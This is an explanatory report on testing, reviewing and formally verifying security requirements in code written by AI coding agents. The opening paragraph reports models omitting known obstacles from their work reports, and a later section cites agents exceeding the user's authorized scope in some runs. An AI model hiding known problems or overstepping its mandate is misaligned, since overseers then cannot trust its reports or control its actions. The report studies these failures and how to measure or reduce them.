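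OpenAI has found that some of its models leave known problems out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to a summary of the company's safety findings in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception". At release, OpenAI reported that the problem appeared in two tests involving obstacles such as a missing file, and that adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced it.

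Such instructions could help when an agent knows that its work is unfinished. In Cloudflare's Matrix server, for example, comments in the code marked authorization checks as still to do, while the README listed them as done. The instructions are less likely to help when the agent never noticed a requirement, because it has no obstacle to report.

### Human reviewers

A person who knows the specification can notice that a check is missing, but close reading may not be enough, as Cloudflare's line-by-line review of its OAuth library showed. Duarte and colleagues point out that a reviewer has to check access control in the source route by route, which takes a long time in a large application.

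A tool can shorten the reading, but the reviewer then sees only what the tool selects. This happened in Dhuri's own study, which counted how often agents asked a person before taking a destructive action. Dhuri's software flagged seven messages, and Dhuri read and confirmed all seven. A later search of the unflagged messages found 21 more, so the first review had missed three quarters of the cases.

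Absentia assigns its highest confidence to most of its 77 reports, so a reviewer with time to read only ten has little help in choosing them.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a flaw is real. Two of the researchers working with Bai and colleagues independently judged 35 of the flagged patches and disagreed on whether five of them were failures. They had the task description and the scanner's findings, which is more help than a reviewer of an ordinary code change usually gets.

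None of these results measures how often people reviewing AI-written changes notice an absent check. The reviewers were researchers looking for flaws, and most of them started from a list of suspicious places. A developer approving an agent's work may have no such list and may mainly want to know whether the new feature works. Open-source maintainers merged flawed AI-written security patches, which suggests that ordinary review is less thorough, but many of those flaws were in code the maintainers could see.

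## How can an implementation be tested against the specification itself?

A conformance test starts from the specification instead of the code. The tester takes one stated requirement, works out what a program must do in a particular case, and tries that case. Because the tests come from the specification, they can cover a check that the programmer or coding agent never thought of.

### From a requirement to a verdict

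A domain name such as www.example.org consists of labels separated by dots. An example from *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the rule in RFC 2181 that each label must have between 1 and 63 bytes. Suppose a coding agent has written the part of a DNS server that loads names from a text file. Testing it against this rule takes five steps:

1. Copy the requirement from the RFC and note its section number.
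2. Choose inputs on both sides of the limit, here one name with a label of 63 letters and another with a label of 64.
3. Write down the expected results. The server must load the first name and refuse the second.
4. Run both inputs.
5. Compare the results with the expected ones. If the server loads the 64-letter label, the length check is missing or wrong.

Ordinary names are far shorter than the limit, so a functional test would pass whether or not the server checks the length. Testing the 63-letter name catches a server that refuses every name.

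In this example, the RFC gives the expected results. It is much harder to tell by reading whether a program should accept a long cryptographic message, so testers may compare the program with a trusted reference. Kozyreva and Hoque, for example, ran 30,000 test messages through signature software and checked the results against those of a formally proven program.

If no reference exists, testers can compare independent implementations, as Jacobsen and colleagues did with the RPKI validators. This method, called *differential testing*, doesn't show which implementation is wrong. In *Chai* (2026), AI agents chose the inputs for such comparisons. They tested 47 libraries that handle certificates, login tokens and single sign-on messages, and reported more than 100 findings. One was a critical flaw in how the wolfSSL library validated certificate chains, which its maintainers patched within hours.

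### Test suites written by people

OpenID Connect is a standard built on OAuth that lets people log in with an account they hold elsewhere. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standard, runs a free, open-source conformance suite. The suite tests a server by acting as a client and sending it requests. According to the foundation's *Conformance Testing for OpenID Connect OPs*, developers choose test plans for the parts of the standard that their server supports, such as automatic client registration. A server qualifies for certification if no test fails or stops early, though warnings and skipped tests are acceptable. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that certification is required to take part in Brazil's Open Banking system.

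The OpenID Foundation's registration standard requires the redirect address in every authorization request to match a registered address exactly. The foundation's conformance suite tests this by sending a request with an unregistered address. Cloudflare's OAuth library originally didn't check for a match. The library implements only OAuth, so the suite's OpenID Connect test plans would probably not run on it unchanged, but its developers could have copied this test.

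A related test exposed a missing check in Canaille, an open-source identity server. The suite registered a client with two redirect addresses and then sent a request that named neither. Canaille's *Ensure authorization requests have a valid redirect URI* records that the test failed because the server sent the user back to the client when it should have shown an error page.

When a server does show an error page, the suite needs a person to confirm it. go-oidc-provider's *OFCS conformance status* reports one developer's run of 164 tests in April 2026. None failed, 138 passed and five did not apply. The other 21 needed a person's confirmation, including the test with an unregistered redirect address. A coding agent told to work until no test fails could stop before anyone has confirmed that result.

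Wycheproof, another established suite, covers cryptographic algorithms rather than exchanges between programs. Each of its test vectors pairs an input with the result a correct library must produce. Many inputs are deliberately invalid, and the library must reject them. C2SP, the community project that maintains the vectors, lists dozens of algorithms, from the long-established RSA to ML-KEM, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Wycheproof's maintainers used to test other people's libraries directly, but this revealed flaws only after they were in the code, so the maintainers now ask developers to run the vectors on every change. Trail of Bits, a security company, has packaged Wycheproof as instructions that Claude Code can load.

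When Google (2016) launched Wycheproof, it warned that passing the tests shows only that a library resists the attacks they cover, not that it is secure.

Some of the best evidence on whether a shared test suite makes software follow its specification comes from the database company MongoDB. It maintains client libraries in a dozen programming languages and has written the underlying logic separately nine times. *The Polyglot's Dilemma* (Davis, Mikola and Yemin, 2026) describes eleven years of testing these libraries. Engineers write each test once, by hand, and a small program in each library runs it. A test can trigger a fault in the database server, such as closing the connection during an update. It then checks both what the library returned and what messages it sent.

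Five of the libraries were late to adopt the tests for one large specification, so Davis and colleagues could compare bugs before and after. The yearly number of bugs that violated the specification fell by 49% to 86% in four libraries. It rose by 142% in the fifth, the Node.js library, which passed the tests but had many faults in a feature for writing several records at once. The study had no control group, and bugs tend to become rarer as software matures. Each library had only a handful of these bugs. The specification also covers reading and writing data, not security.

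No published report seems to describe testing AI-written code with either Wycheproof or the OpenID suite. The nearest case is *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), in which coding agents wrote cryptographic and protocol software. Philipp proved some properties of the code and also checked it with official test vectors and against existing programs such as OpenSSH.

The test vectors exposed a mistake in the agent's version of FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a secret key. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the larger ones pack more bits into each number. The agent's code always packed two bits, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed every proof and failed only on the vectors for the larger sizes.

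### Models that read the standard

Writing a test suite by hand takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using models to find the requirements. They tested the three methods below on established software, so the results don't show how many faults the methods would find in programs written by coding agents.

CornerCase has GPT-5 read an RFC one section at a time and copy out every sentence that limits which inputs are valid. For each sentence, GPT-5 then writes several tests just inside and just outside the limit. A script runs the tests on several implementations and lists the cases in which their results differ. A model ranks these cases by how likely they are to be real bugs, and a person checks the most likely ones.

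Singha and colleagues applied this method to 38 implementations of five protocols. The 2,026 tests produced 1,059 disagreements, from which the researchers identified 42 bugs. Developers had acknowledged 26 of the bugs and fixed 18 of those. The most common kind was missing validation, in which a program accepts something it should reject under the standard. For example, the routing program GoBGP accepted a route that already contained the identifier of its own group of networks. The RFC requires routers to reject such routes because they can cause traffic to loop.

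The researchers also tried giving the model the whole RFC and asking for tests in a single prompt.

| Protocol | Tests, single prompt | Disagreements, single prompt | Tests, CornerCase | Disagreements, CornerCase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMTP (email) | 25 | 20 | 630 | 526 |
| DNS | 20 | 11 | 213 | 156 |
| BGP (routing) | 12 | 2 | 98 | 64 |
| HTTP (web) | 27 | 13 | 757 | 297 |
| QUIC (transport) | 20 | 0 | 328 | 16 |

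Singha and colleagues report finding up to 22 times as many disagreements as with a single prompt. That figure appears to come from a BGP experiment that only split the RFC into sections. The table shows increases of 14 to 32 times for the full method, excluding QUIC, for which the single prompt found no disagreements.

Much of the increase comes from running more tests. On SMTP, 80% of the single-prompt tests and 83% of CornerCase's produced a disagreement, and on HTTP the single prompt had the higher share. A fairer comparison would have the single prompt produce as many tests as CornerCase. The comparison also counts disagreements, many of which have the same cause or are harmless, so it doesn't show how many bugs each method would have found.

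The number of requirements extracted matters more to someone who gives a coding agent an entire standard. From the RFC on web addresses, which the HTTP tests used, the model extracted 28 requirements when it read the whole document at once and 239 when it read one section at a time. Neither number is necessarily the true total, but the model evidently missed many requirements when it read everything at once.

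Encrypted protocols are harder to test because a server will refuse a message that contains an encryption mistake, whether or not the server enforces the rule being tested. SeriCrypt avoids this by having a model describe a protocol's messages and calculations in a formal notation. People correct the description, and a conventional program uses it to produce the actual messages. Chen and colleagues could therefore break one rule at a time in an otherwise valid message.

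Researchers tested 125 security requirements from six protocols with 364 test cases and found five violations, four of them new. Four of the five were in TLSE, a small library for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. For example, TLSE accepted a certificate signed with MD5, an obsolete hash function. The fifth was in the VPN program strongSwan, which failed to answer a request. The researchers chose requirements that they could violate by changing a field in a message, so the 125 cover only part of what the standards demand.

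The SeriCrypt study also tested whether Gemini 3 Pro Preview could write complete clients for the six protocols. None of its 30 attempts completed a handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. In four of the protocols, the main obstacle was calculating the keys. SeriCrypt completed the handshake in all ten configurations tested, but with more human help. People had corrected the model's descriptions, which were on average more than 94% accurate before correction, and had written a small program for each protocol to read the server's replies.

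Philipp's agents wrote software for three of these protocols, and it worked with OpenSSL, strongSwan and OpenSSH. The agents used newer models and received repeated feedback from tests and real servers. The 30 failures therefore don't show that models can't write such clients.

A model can also compare the standard with the source code without running any tests. *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such tool, known as RFCAudit or RFCScan. The tool first summarises every function, file and folder. For each section of the RFC, it uses the summaries to find the relevant code, fetches related functions if necessary, and checks whether the code meets that section's requirements. It reviews its reasoning before reporting a bug.

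On six protocol implementations, the tool made 83 reports, of which 68 (81.9%) were correct. Merging reports of the same fault left 47 bugs, 40 of them new, and developers had confirmed or fixed 20 of the 47. About half the bugs were things missing from the code, such as a check on how many times other machines had forwarded a packet. On average, an analysis using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, took 81 minutes and cost about $5. Given the same RFC sections, GitHub Copilot with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 37 bugs, but only 36.3% of its reports were correct.

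Precision doesn't measure how many bugs a tool misses. RFCAudit's self-review raised precision from 35.7% to 81.9%, but it may also have discarded some real bugs. In the software for Babel, a routing protocol, the tool found 13 bugs without the review and 10 with it.

### Wrong verdicts and shared mistakes

All these methods need a stated requirement. CornerCase doesn't extract rules that a standard only implies, such as the rule that a single TCP packet should not be used to both open and close a connection. It also processes one RFC at a time, although some rules depend on several. If an application's access rules aren't written down, these methods can't derive tests for them.

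A test can also be too weak, like the policy tests that missed most of the planted errors. A 2023 entry in the OpenID Foundation's *Certification* issue tracker describes this problem in the test for unregistered redirect addresses. The test replaced the last part of the registered address. Some servers wrongly accept the registered address with extra text after it, but they could still pass by rejecting the test's address. The working group supported a proposal for the test to add text to the end of the registered address instead.

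Other tests require more than the specification does. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Conformance Testing for FAPI 2 and FAPI1 Advanced-Final OPs*, some servers must support a particular value that the standard doesn't require, because the tests won't run correctly without it. An agent that treats the test suite as the specification would implement support for that value as if the standard required it.

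When a test fails, the fault may be in the test. Davis and colleagues suggest judging a model-written test by running it on several libraries. If every library fails, the test is probably wrong, but if only some fail, it may have found a bug. This is sensible for ordinary faults, but it would reject a correct test of a requirement that the programmers of every library had overlooked.

Differential testing has the same weakness, since it can't detect an error that all the implementations share. The 42 AI-written DNS programs that lacked the letter-case check would all have accepted the same forged reply, so comparing them would not have revealed the missing check.

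An agent that misreads the standard can repeat the mistake in its own tests, so it is useful to test its code against an independent program. Philipp gives an example from SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two sides of an SSH connection calculate their encryption keys separately, using the same formula. The agent swapped two values in the formula. If it had also written the program at the other end with the same mistake, the keys would have matched and the two sides could have communicated. The error was discovered because the other program was OpenSSH, which could not exchange encrypted messages with the agent's code. But an independent program that follows the standard rarely sends the messages that the code must refuse, so such tests are much better at finding wrong calculations than missing checks.

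## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

*Formal verification* covers all of a program's inputs at once, whereas even a well-chosen test tries only particular ones. Somebody writes a property of the program in formal logic, and a proof checker checks a proof that the property follows from the code. Coding agents can now write these proofs as well as the code, so the method takes much less human effort, but somebody still has to state the right property.

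### A rule and its proof

In the document-sharing service, one function could decide who may delete a document. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, it takes two lines:

```lean
def mayDelete (user owner : String) : Bool :=
  user == owner
```

The property to prove is that for every user and every owner, if the function returns true, the user is the owner:

```lean
∀ user owner, mayDelete user owner = true → user = owner
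```

The proof replaces `mayDelete` with its definition. That leaves the statement "if the user equals the owner, then the user equals the owner", which is true for any names, so nobody has to test them one by one. If a programmer later changed the function to return true for everyone, the proof would fail.

A function that refuses everybody also has this property. To rule that out, the programmer has to prove a second one, that the owner always gets permission. Even then, the two proofs rest on several assumptions:

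- The delete function calls `mayDelete` before it deletes anything, and obeys the answer.
- `user` is the person who has logged in, and `owner` is the document's current owner.
- The proof checker is sound, and the compiler translates the program correctly.

The properties may also be incomplete. Suppose the service must keep any document that a court has ordered it to preserve. Neither property covers court orders, so an owner could delete such a document and both proofs would remain valid.

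### Proving that an engine enforces its rules

The developers of Cedar, the policy language from Amazon Web Services, proved properties of a model of their policy engine. The model is 1,673 lines of Lean (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). The proofs show, for example, that the model denies by default, that `forbid` overrides `permit`, and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

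Customers run a separate engine, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. The developers considered the tools for proving Rust code correct too limited, so they test the engine against the model instead. Every day, a program generates millions of random policies and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any difference. The proofs revealed four bugs, and the tests revealed 21. Ten of the 21 were differences between the engine and the model, and eight were in the code that reads and prints policies, which has no model. According to Lean's website, AWS releases no new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

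All four bugs that the proofs revealed were in the validator, which checks policies against a schema before use. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when deciding a request, so a `forbid` rule with a misspelled attribute would have no effect. The developers proved that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error if the requests also fit the schema.

These proofs are about the engine, but AWS also has tools that analyse the policies themselves. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proved five of these tools correct, assuming the logic solver they use is sound. One checks whether a policy refuses every request. In a trial on eight example applications, a demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three. But such a tool could detect that "assigned" is missing from the nurse rule only if it had a separate statement of the intended rule, like the one AutoCedar builds with its reviewer.

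Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, took a different approach and generated the enforcement code from its specification. They used EverParse, a tool that produces C programs for checking data formats and proves that each program accepts exactly the data its format allows. Their system packs the rules, the request and the user's session into 75 bytes, and the format allows only combinations in which some rule permits the request. One address in their example has two rules:

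| Rule | Methods | Minimum role | Required permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET, POST | Administrator | Configure |
| 2 | GET | Operator | Read sensors |

An operator who may read sensors sends a POST request. The program refuses it because rule 1 requires a higher role and rule 2 covers only GET. The same operator's GET request matches rule 2. Empty rule slots hold a reserved value that matches no request, so the program refuses every request when a policy has no rules. Changing a rule changes only the data, and the proof still applies.

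The machine-checked proof covers only part of the argument. A short proof on paper connects the byte format to the access rules, and unverified code copies the values into the 75 bytes. If that code put a value in the wrong place, the program would correctly evaluate the wrong data. The component that assigns roles at login is also unverified.

Iammongkol and colleagues write of their method and Cedar's, "Neither approach eliminates trust; both relocate it." Their method proves that the code matches the specification, while Cedar checks this only on sampled cases, but their language is much more limited. It has no wildcards, and the proof tool ran out of memory at 32 rules unless the researchers split the rules into groups. The language also can't express the hospital's nurse rule, because it has no field for the nurse assigned to a record. If an author settled for the rule that admits every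 nurse, the method would produce a program and a proof that it enforces that broader rule.

### Proving protocol code

The largest example of agents writing verified protocol code is in the online book about F*, another language for programs and proofs. In that book, *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server* reports that agents using GPT-5.5 produced a first verified version in about two weeks, for about $3,000. Project Everest, a long-running research effort, had verified many parts of TLS but never completed the proof for the handshake. The agents' version covers one common configuration, with a single cipher and no resumed sessions.

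People planned the work and gave the agents a small verified calculator server as a template for the TLS client. They then used the client as the template for the TLS server. The agents wrote the specification too, from their knowledge of TLS and with the RFC as a reference. In a few thousand lines, it describes a state machine and defines which state changes each event permits. Each state records the messages so far, the keys and a log of events. For example, the client may record that it has verified the server's signature only if it has already validated the server's certificate and the signature is valid.

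The checker confirmed that the client and server follow this specification in every run, so nobody has to read the 130,000 lines of implementation to check. To test the specification itself, the agents proved that a client and server that have seen the same messages will calculate the same keys. The finished programs also exchanged messages with OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. Nobody proved that an eavesdropper can't learn the keys. The programs rely on OpenSSL to validate certificates, on a separately verified library for the cryptography, and on a few hundred lines of unverified C.

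Neither check on the specification would reveal a missing signature rule, because both involve only honest parties. The specification does contain the rule, but a reviewer can confirm this only by reading it.

*AutoTam* addresses security against an attacker who controls the network, which the F* work left unproved. A protocol written in its language runs as a program and also translates into a model for Tamarin. The paper proves that every run of the program has a counterpart in the model, so a security property that holds for every run of the model also holds for the program. This result assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable and that the translation of each basic operation is correct.

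The researchers wrote both sides of WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, in 465 lines, and their program worked with two existing implementations. After they added one helper statement by hand, Tamarin proved in six minutes that the handshake keeps its keys secret and that both sides agree on them. A handshake that could never finish would also keep its keys secret, so they used Tamarin to prove that this one can finish.

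As the paper acknowledges, this program lacks WireGuard's mechanism for rejecting repeated messages after the handshake. All the proofs still succeeded because the properties being proved covered only the handshake.

### The dispute over Cryspen's software

Cryspen develops cryptographic software and proves parts of it correct. In early 2026, Symbolic Software, the consultancy of the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, criticized Cryspen's work in a series of audits. Symbolic Software sells such audits and later released a library that competes with one of Cryspen's, but it published the relevant code with its findings.

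Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (March 2026) reports five bugs. One is in an adapter that lets a TLS library use Cryspen's algorithms. Each encrypted message should end with an authentication tag, which lets the receiver detect changes. The adapter's code for TLS 1.2 calculated the tag and then discarded it. A receiver that follows the standard rejects messages without the tag, so a functional test against an ordinary TLS 1.2 server would have exposed the bug.

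A more dangerous bug causes no visible failure. Bertie, Cryspen's small TLS 1.3 implementation, checks that a server holds the private key for its certificate but doesn't check who issued the certificate or whose name is on it. It connects normally to legitimate servers, but it would also accept a certificate made by an impostor.

*Formal Security and Functional Verification of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations in Rust* (Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes Bertie as verified for both security and functional correctness. According to *Cryptographic protocol verification with hax* (Kiefer and Schneider-Bensch, 2024), Cryspen had proved that when a client finishes a handshake with its intended server, that server took part, unless an attacker had obtained one of the secret keys. For a client that accepts any certificate, this can hold only if the model identifies the intended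 server's key in some other way. Kiefer and Schneider-Bensch don't explain how their model does this, but they wrote by hand the part that sets up the client and server. Bertie's package description on Lib.rs (2023), a catalogue of Rust software, calls it "not yet ready for public consumption".

Symbolic Software had already reported errors in the proofs themselves. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, covers ML-KEM, and its *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) covers ML-DSA, a digital signature method. The table shows where the bugs reported in these two posts and the March audit were.

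| Bug | Inside the proved part? |
|---|---|
| Adapter drops the authentication tag | No |
| Adapter rejects about 75% of valid signatures of a common type | No |
| Bertie doesn't check a certificate's issuer or name | No; the check was absent, although the surrounding handshake had a proof |
| Bertie crashes on a malformed key | Unclear; Cryspen's method can prove that code doesn't crash, but the audit doesn't say whether it covered this file |
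| ML-DSA code for small devices produces a hash of the wrong length | Apparently not; the audit mentions no proof of this code |
| Two departures from the ML-DSA standard in running code | No |
| Two errors in the ML-KEM specification | Yes, but the running code was correct |
| False statement in an ML-KEM proof | Yes, but the checker skipped this proof by default |
| Wrong multiplication rule in the ML-DSA specification | Yes |

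The finding about the hash may be mistaken. Symbolic Software says the standard requires 256 bytes and the code produces 32, but the standard for this hash function counts its output in bits, and 256 bits are 32 bytes.

In one of the ML-KEM errors, the specification was wrong but the code was right. ML-KEM compresses numbers and later expands them by multiplying by 3,329 and dividing by a power of two. To round correctly, the program must add half the divisor before dividing. The specification always added 1,664, which is correct only for compressing, where the divisor is 3,329. When expanding with a divisor of 1,024, it turned 0 into 1, but the standard requires 0. Cryspen's program did this correctly, so trying to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the build system accepted the proof connecting them without checking it, and Cryspen's documentation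 listed the module as verified.

Cryspen replied on 12 February, before the TLS findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argued that proofs cover only the verified modules, that the rest of the code needs testing and review, and that Cryspen documents which modules are verified. He acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified code and two past specification errors in HACL*, an older library, but said that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software responded by publishing the ML-KEM errors.

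Bhargavan's claim holds up fairly well if "verified code" means running code with a completed proof, since none of the reported bugs clearly breaks a proved property. But Symbolic Software is right that users couldn't rely on the documentation to find out which proofs the checker had run. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 bugs in two of Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but also found that the two projects differed considerably in how they documented and automatically ran their proofs.

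The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and then used the fixes without credit. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be patient and work constructively with Cryspen. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, reports that Cryspen later filed its own security advisories. It quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register, a technology news site, that "we did not do great with these advisories".

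### Whether the specification contains the requirement

A proof can show whether code matches its specification, but not whether the specification contains every necessary requirement. If an agent had proved Cloudflare's OAuth library correct against a specification that required the redirect check only at the token endpoint, the library would still have lacked the more important check.

In the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, AWS engineer Pant (2026) advises developers to validate the specification before generating the code and proof. AWS had an unusually good way to do this when it replaced an existing authorization engine with a verified one, because it could compare the two, which a team building something new cannot do. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, AWS engineers compared the new engine's behaviour with the old one's on 10¹⁵ samples from production.

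## How should a security specification be written when a machine will implement it?

The one piece of advice with good experimental support is to state each security requirement explicitly, even if the model has already learned it. Most other published advice rests on cases where ignoring it caused trouble, or on the opinions of people who build specification tools. The table grades the evidence for six recurring pieces of advice. "Measured" means somebody compared results with and without the practice. "Cases" means published examples support the practice, but no comparison isolates its effect.

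| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State every requirement, including those a model can recite | Measured |
| Write what the program must refuse as well as what it must do | Cases |
| Give each requirement an identifier, a scope and a test | Cases; links to code measured only for ordinary functions |
| Keep requirements on one matter together | Cases and opinion |
| Record rules that exist only in old code | Cases; measured as a way of finding bugs |
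| Say what to do when a requirement cannot be met | Cases; measured by OpenAI for ordinary obstacles |

### State every requirement

In the DNS experiment, most models could name the letter-case check, but no program contained it until the specification required it. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested the same advice on more ordinary code. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each did 50 back-end tasks twice, once with the task alone and once with a fixed 267-word text before it. The text listed about a dozen rules that an experienced engineer in finance or health care would take for granted, such as storing passwords only as slow, salted hashes, and none referred to a particular task. Nine automatic checkers then looked for specific mistakes in the code.

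| Kind of task | Programs in each condition | Mistakes without the text | Mistakes with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60 | 66 | 8 |
| Requests that a client may repeat | 60 | 32 | 2 |
| Dates and times | 60 | 31 | 5 |
| Log-in and access | 70 | 19 | 8 |

All five models improved when given the text. Bandit, a scanner whose developers knew nothing of these rules, found 53 medium or severe problems in code written without the text and 11 in code written with it.

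The result is weaker for access control than the totals suggest. Log-in and access tasks improved least, and none of the nine checkers looks for a missing ownership check. Dhuri wrote the rules and the checkers, and did not test whether the programs worked. Dhuri also did not compare the rules with neutral text of the same length, so the longer prompt alone may have helped. However, two tasks that already specified time zones produced no date mistakes in either condition, which suggests that stating the requirement is what matters.

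In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Darko Andročec had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 complete web applications from written descriptions, with and without one paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced scanner findings per application by about a third for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall reduction was in problems with settings, such as missing security headers and cookie attributes, and nobody confirmed that the findings were exploitable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that security requirements improve default settings than that they improve access rules.

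The evidence is less clear on how specific the text has to be. Dhuri cites an experiment by Blain and Noiseux in which a general request for secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs by only four percentage points. On BaxBench, however, a general reminder produced most of the improvement that a full list did, so the benefit of detail probably depends on the model and the task.

### Write what the program must refuse

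A program can carry out every permission in a specification and still allow too much. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, looked for this problem in the protocols that AI agents use to call tools and delegate work to each other. They wrote 11 principles for such protocols. One is that a protocol should respond to an error in the most restrictive way. Another is that an agent must not pass on more rights than it holds, which they write as a condition on any two agents *A* and *B*:

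delegation[*A*][*B*] ⊆ capabilities[*A*]

Suppose Ana lets her assistant program read her calendar, and the assistant asks a scheduling agent to find a free hour. The assistant may pass on its right to read the calendar, but the system must refuse if it tries to pass on a right to delete entries, which it doesn't have. According to Zheng and Zhang, Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents places no such limit on delegation. A programmer could follow A2A exactly and produce software that lets the assistant pass on the right to delete entries.

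The researchers turned five protocols into mathematical models and used a tool to search each model for states that break a principle. They report 33 violations and label each by whether the protocol requires the property, recommends it, or does not address it. Many of the violations concern matters that a protocol never mentions, so the total depends partly on which principles the researchers chose.

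Explicit prohibitions also survive later additions to a policy, as in the hospital that forbids nurses to change prescriptions. The nearest measurement is of an agent's own actions, not of what its programs refuse. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of tasks. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, went beyond the user's request in 17.1% of runs, but never when the prompt ended with a statement of what the user had authorized and what was out of scope.

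### Give each requirement an identifier and a test

Each requirement needs a name before anyone can trace it to the code that implements it. Zheng and Zhang record each clause of a specification with its level (MUST, SHOULD, MAY or unspecified), its source, the party it binds, and a mark if its meaning is ambiguous. They extracted 37 clauses from eight documents that specify MCP. They turn each MUST clause into an invariant in the model. If the tool finds a sequence of steps that breaks the invariant, they run the same steps against real software as a test.

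One MCP clause requires servers to sanitize their tools' output, but Zheng and Zhang found that the official library doesn't sanitize it. The word "sanitize" alone doesn't specify what a programmer should remove or what a tester should try. Zheng and Zhang's results on real software are preliminary, and they are withholding some findings until the developers have had time to respond.

In *ReqToCode*, Schlathölter (2026) proposes putting requirement identifiers into the program. A tool turns each requirement into a named piece of code, such as `SWR_101`. Programmers refer to that name in the function that implements the requirement and in the test that checks it. If somebody later removes the requirement, code that still refers to it no longer compiles. A report also lists requirements that no code or test refers to. In an example about vehicle sensors, the report shows that nobody has implemented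 or tested the requirement to log validation failures.

Schlathölter supports the method with this invented example and with experience of using the tool on its own development, but not with an experiment. He acknowledges that a programmer can refer to a requirement in code that doesn't fulfil it. Each requirement also has to be narrow. Cloudflare's OAuth library had only one of the two checks on the redirect address. A single entry for both checks would have looked complete, but separate entries would have shown that one was missing.

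An AI agent can maintain such links while other agents write the program. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses omissions like one by ChatDev, an existing multi-agent tool, which wrote part of a tourism system but left out the condition that the travel agency must have logged in. In TraceDev, one agent links every step and condition in a description to the design, and every element of the design to the code. That agent sends the work back if a link is missing.

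On 58 descriptions from the tourism system, the programs covered 54.8% of the tested behaviour with this agent and 39.9% without it. A language model judged the coverage, and the tests mostly concerned ordinary functions. A link from design to code also shows only that a matching element exists, so a log-in check that accepted everybody could have a complete set of links.

Security requirements are harder to trace to code than functional ones, partly because of how people word them. In *NFR-to-Code Traceability in a Blockchain-IoT System*, Wang, Keung and colleagues (2026) had two senior developers search for the code behind 38 requirements of a system that stores device data on a blockchain. The developers traced 9 of the 11 functional requirements to a file that directly implemented them, but only 3 of the 9 security requirements. They easily found the code for a requirement to encrypt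 messages with a named cipher, SM4. For a broader requirement to prevent anyone from intercepting communication, they found only a configuration file that did not turn on encryption.

Some of the six untraced security requirements may have been met. Wang and colleagues counted only direct evidence in a single file, but security often depends on settings in several files or on the underlying framework. Nine requirements from one system also can't establish a general rate, but they show why a reviewer could have trouble confirming a broadly worded requirement even with the specification at hand.

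In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller record that links each requirement to the threat behind it, the control that addresses it, and the evidence that the control works.

### Limit each requirement to where it applies

Andročec used the same security paragraph, which included rules about passwords, sessions and users' own records, for every application, even one that only greets a visitor by name. Twenty of the descriptions for Node.js applications mentioned no users or accounts. The agents included a package for authentication or sessions in 36 of the 38 applications they built from these descriptions with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it. They seem to have treated the rules as requests for new features.

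This raised the average number of packages that an application directly required from about three to more than six, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in packages from 198 to 344. The number of warnings per package did not increase, so the applications had more warnings because they used more packages. Andročec therefore recommends limiting the requirements to what the application needs and naming suitable packages.

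The evidence for naming packages is promising but weaker. Among the Node.js applications that received the paragraph, 12 used only packages without a complicated build process, and none of these had a high-severity warning. All 67 that used at least one of three packages with such a process had at least one. However, the agents chose the packages themselves, and Claude Code built 11 of the 12 applications that had no high-severity warnings.

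### Keep requirements on one matter together

Scattered definitions contributed to the RPKI failure in which the validator Fort left thousands of Amazon's address blocks unprotected. Specifications for coding agents can become scattered too. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 21 practitioners and an examination of 266 public projects that use tools for writing such specifications. The two most common tools, Spec Kit and OpenSpec, start a new document for each change to the software, so rules about logging in could end up in a dozen documents.

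OpenSpec later merges each change into one document per feature, while Spec Kit leaves this decision to the team. Some practitioners built their own workflows around one document per feature, which they update as the software changes. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure whether this produces better code.

When a specification spans several documents, Zheng and Zhang use a fixed order of authority. Binding text comes first, followed by data formats, diagrams and existing implementations. They record any conflict as an ambiguity, so that nobody settles it without others knowing.

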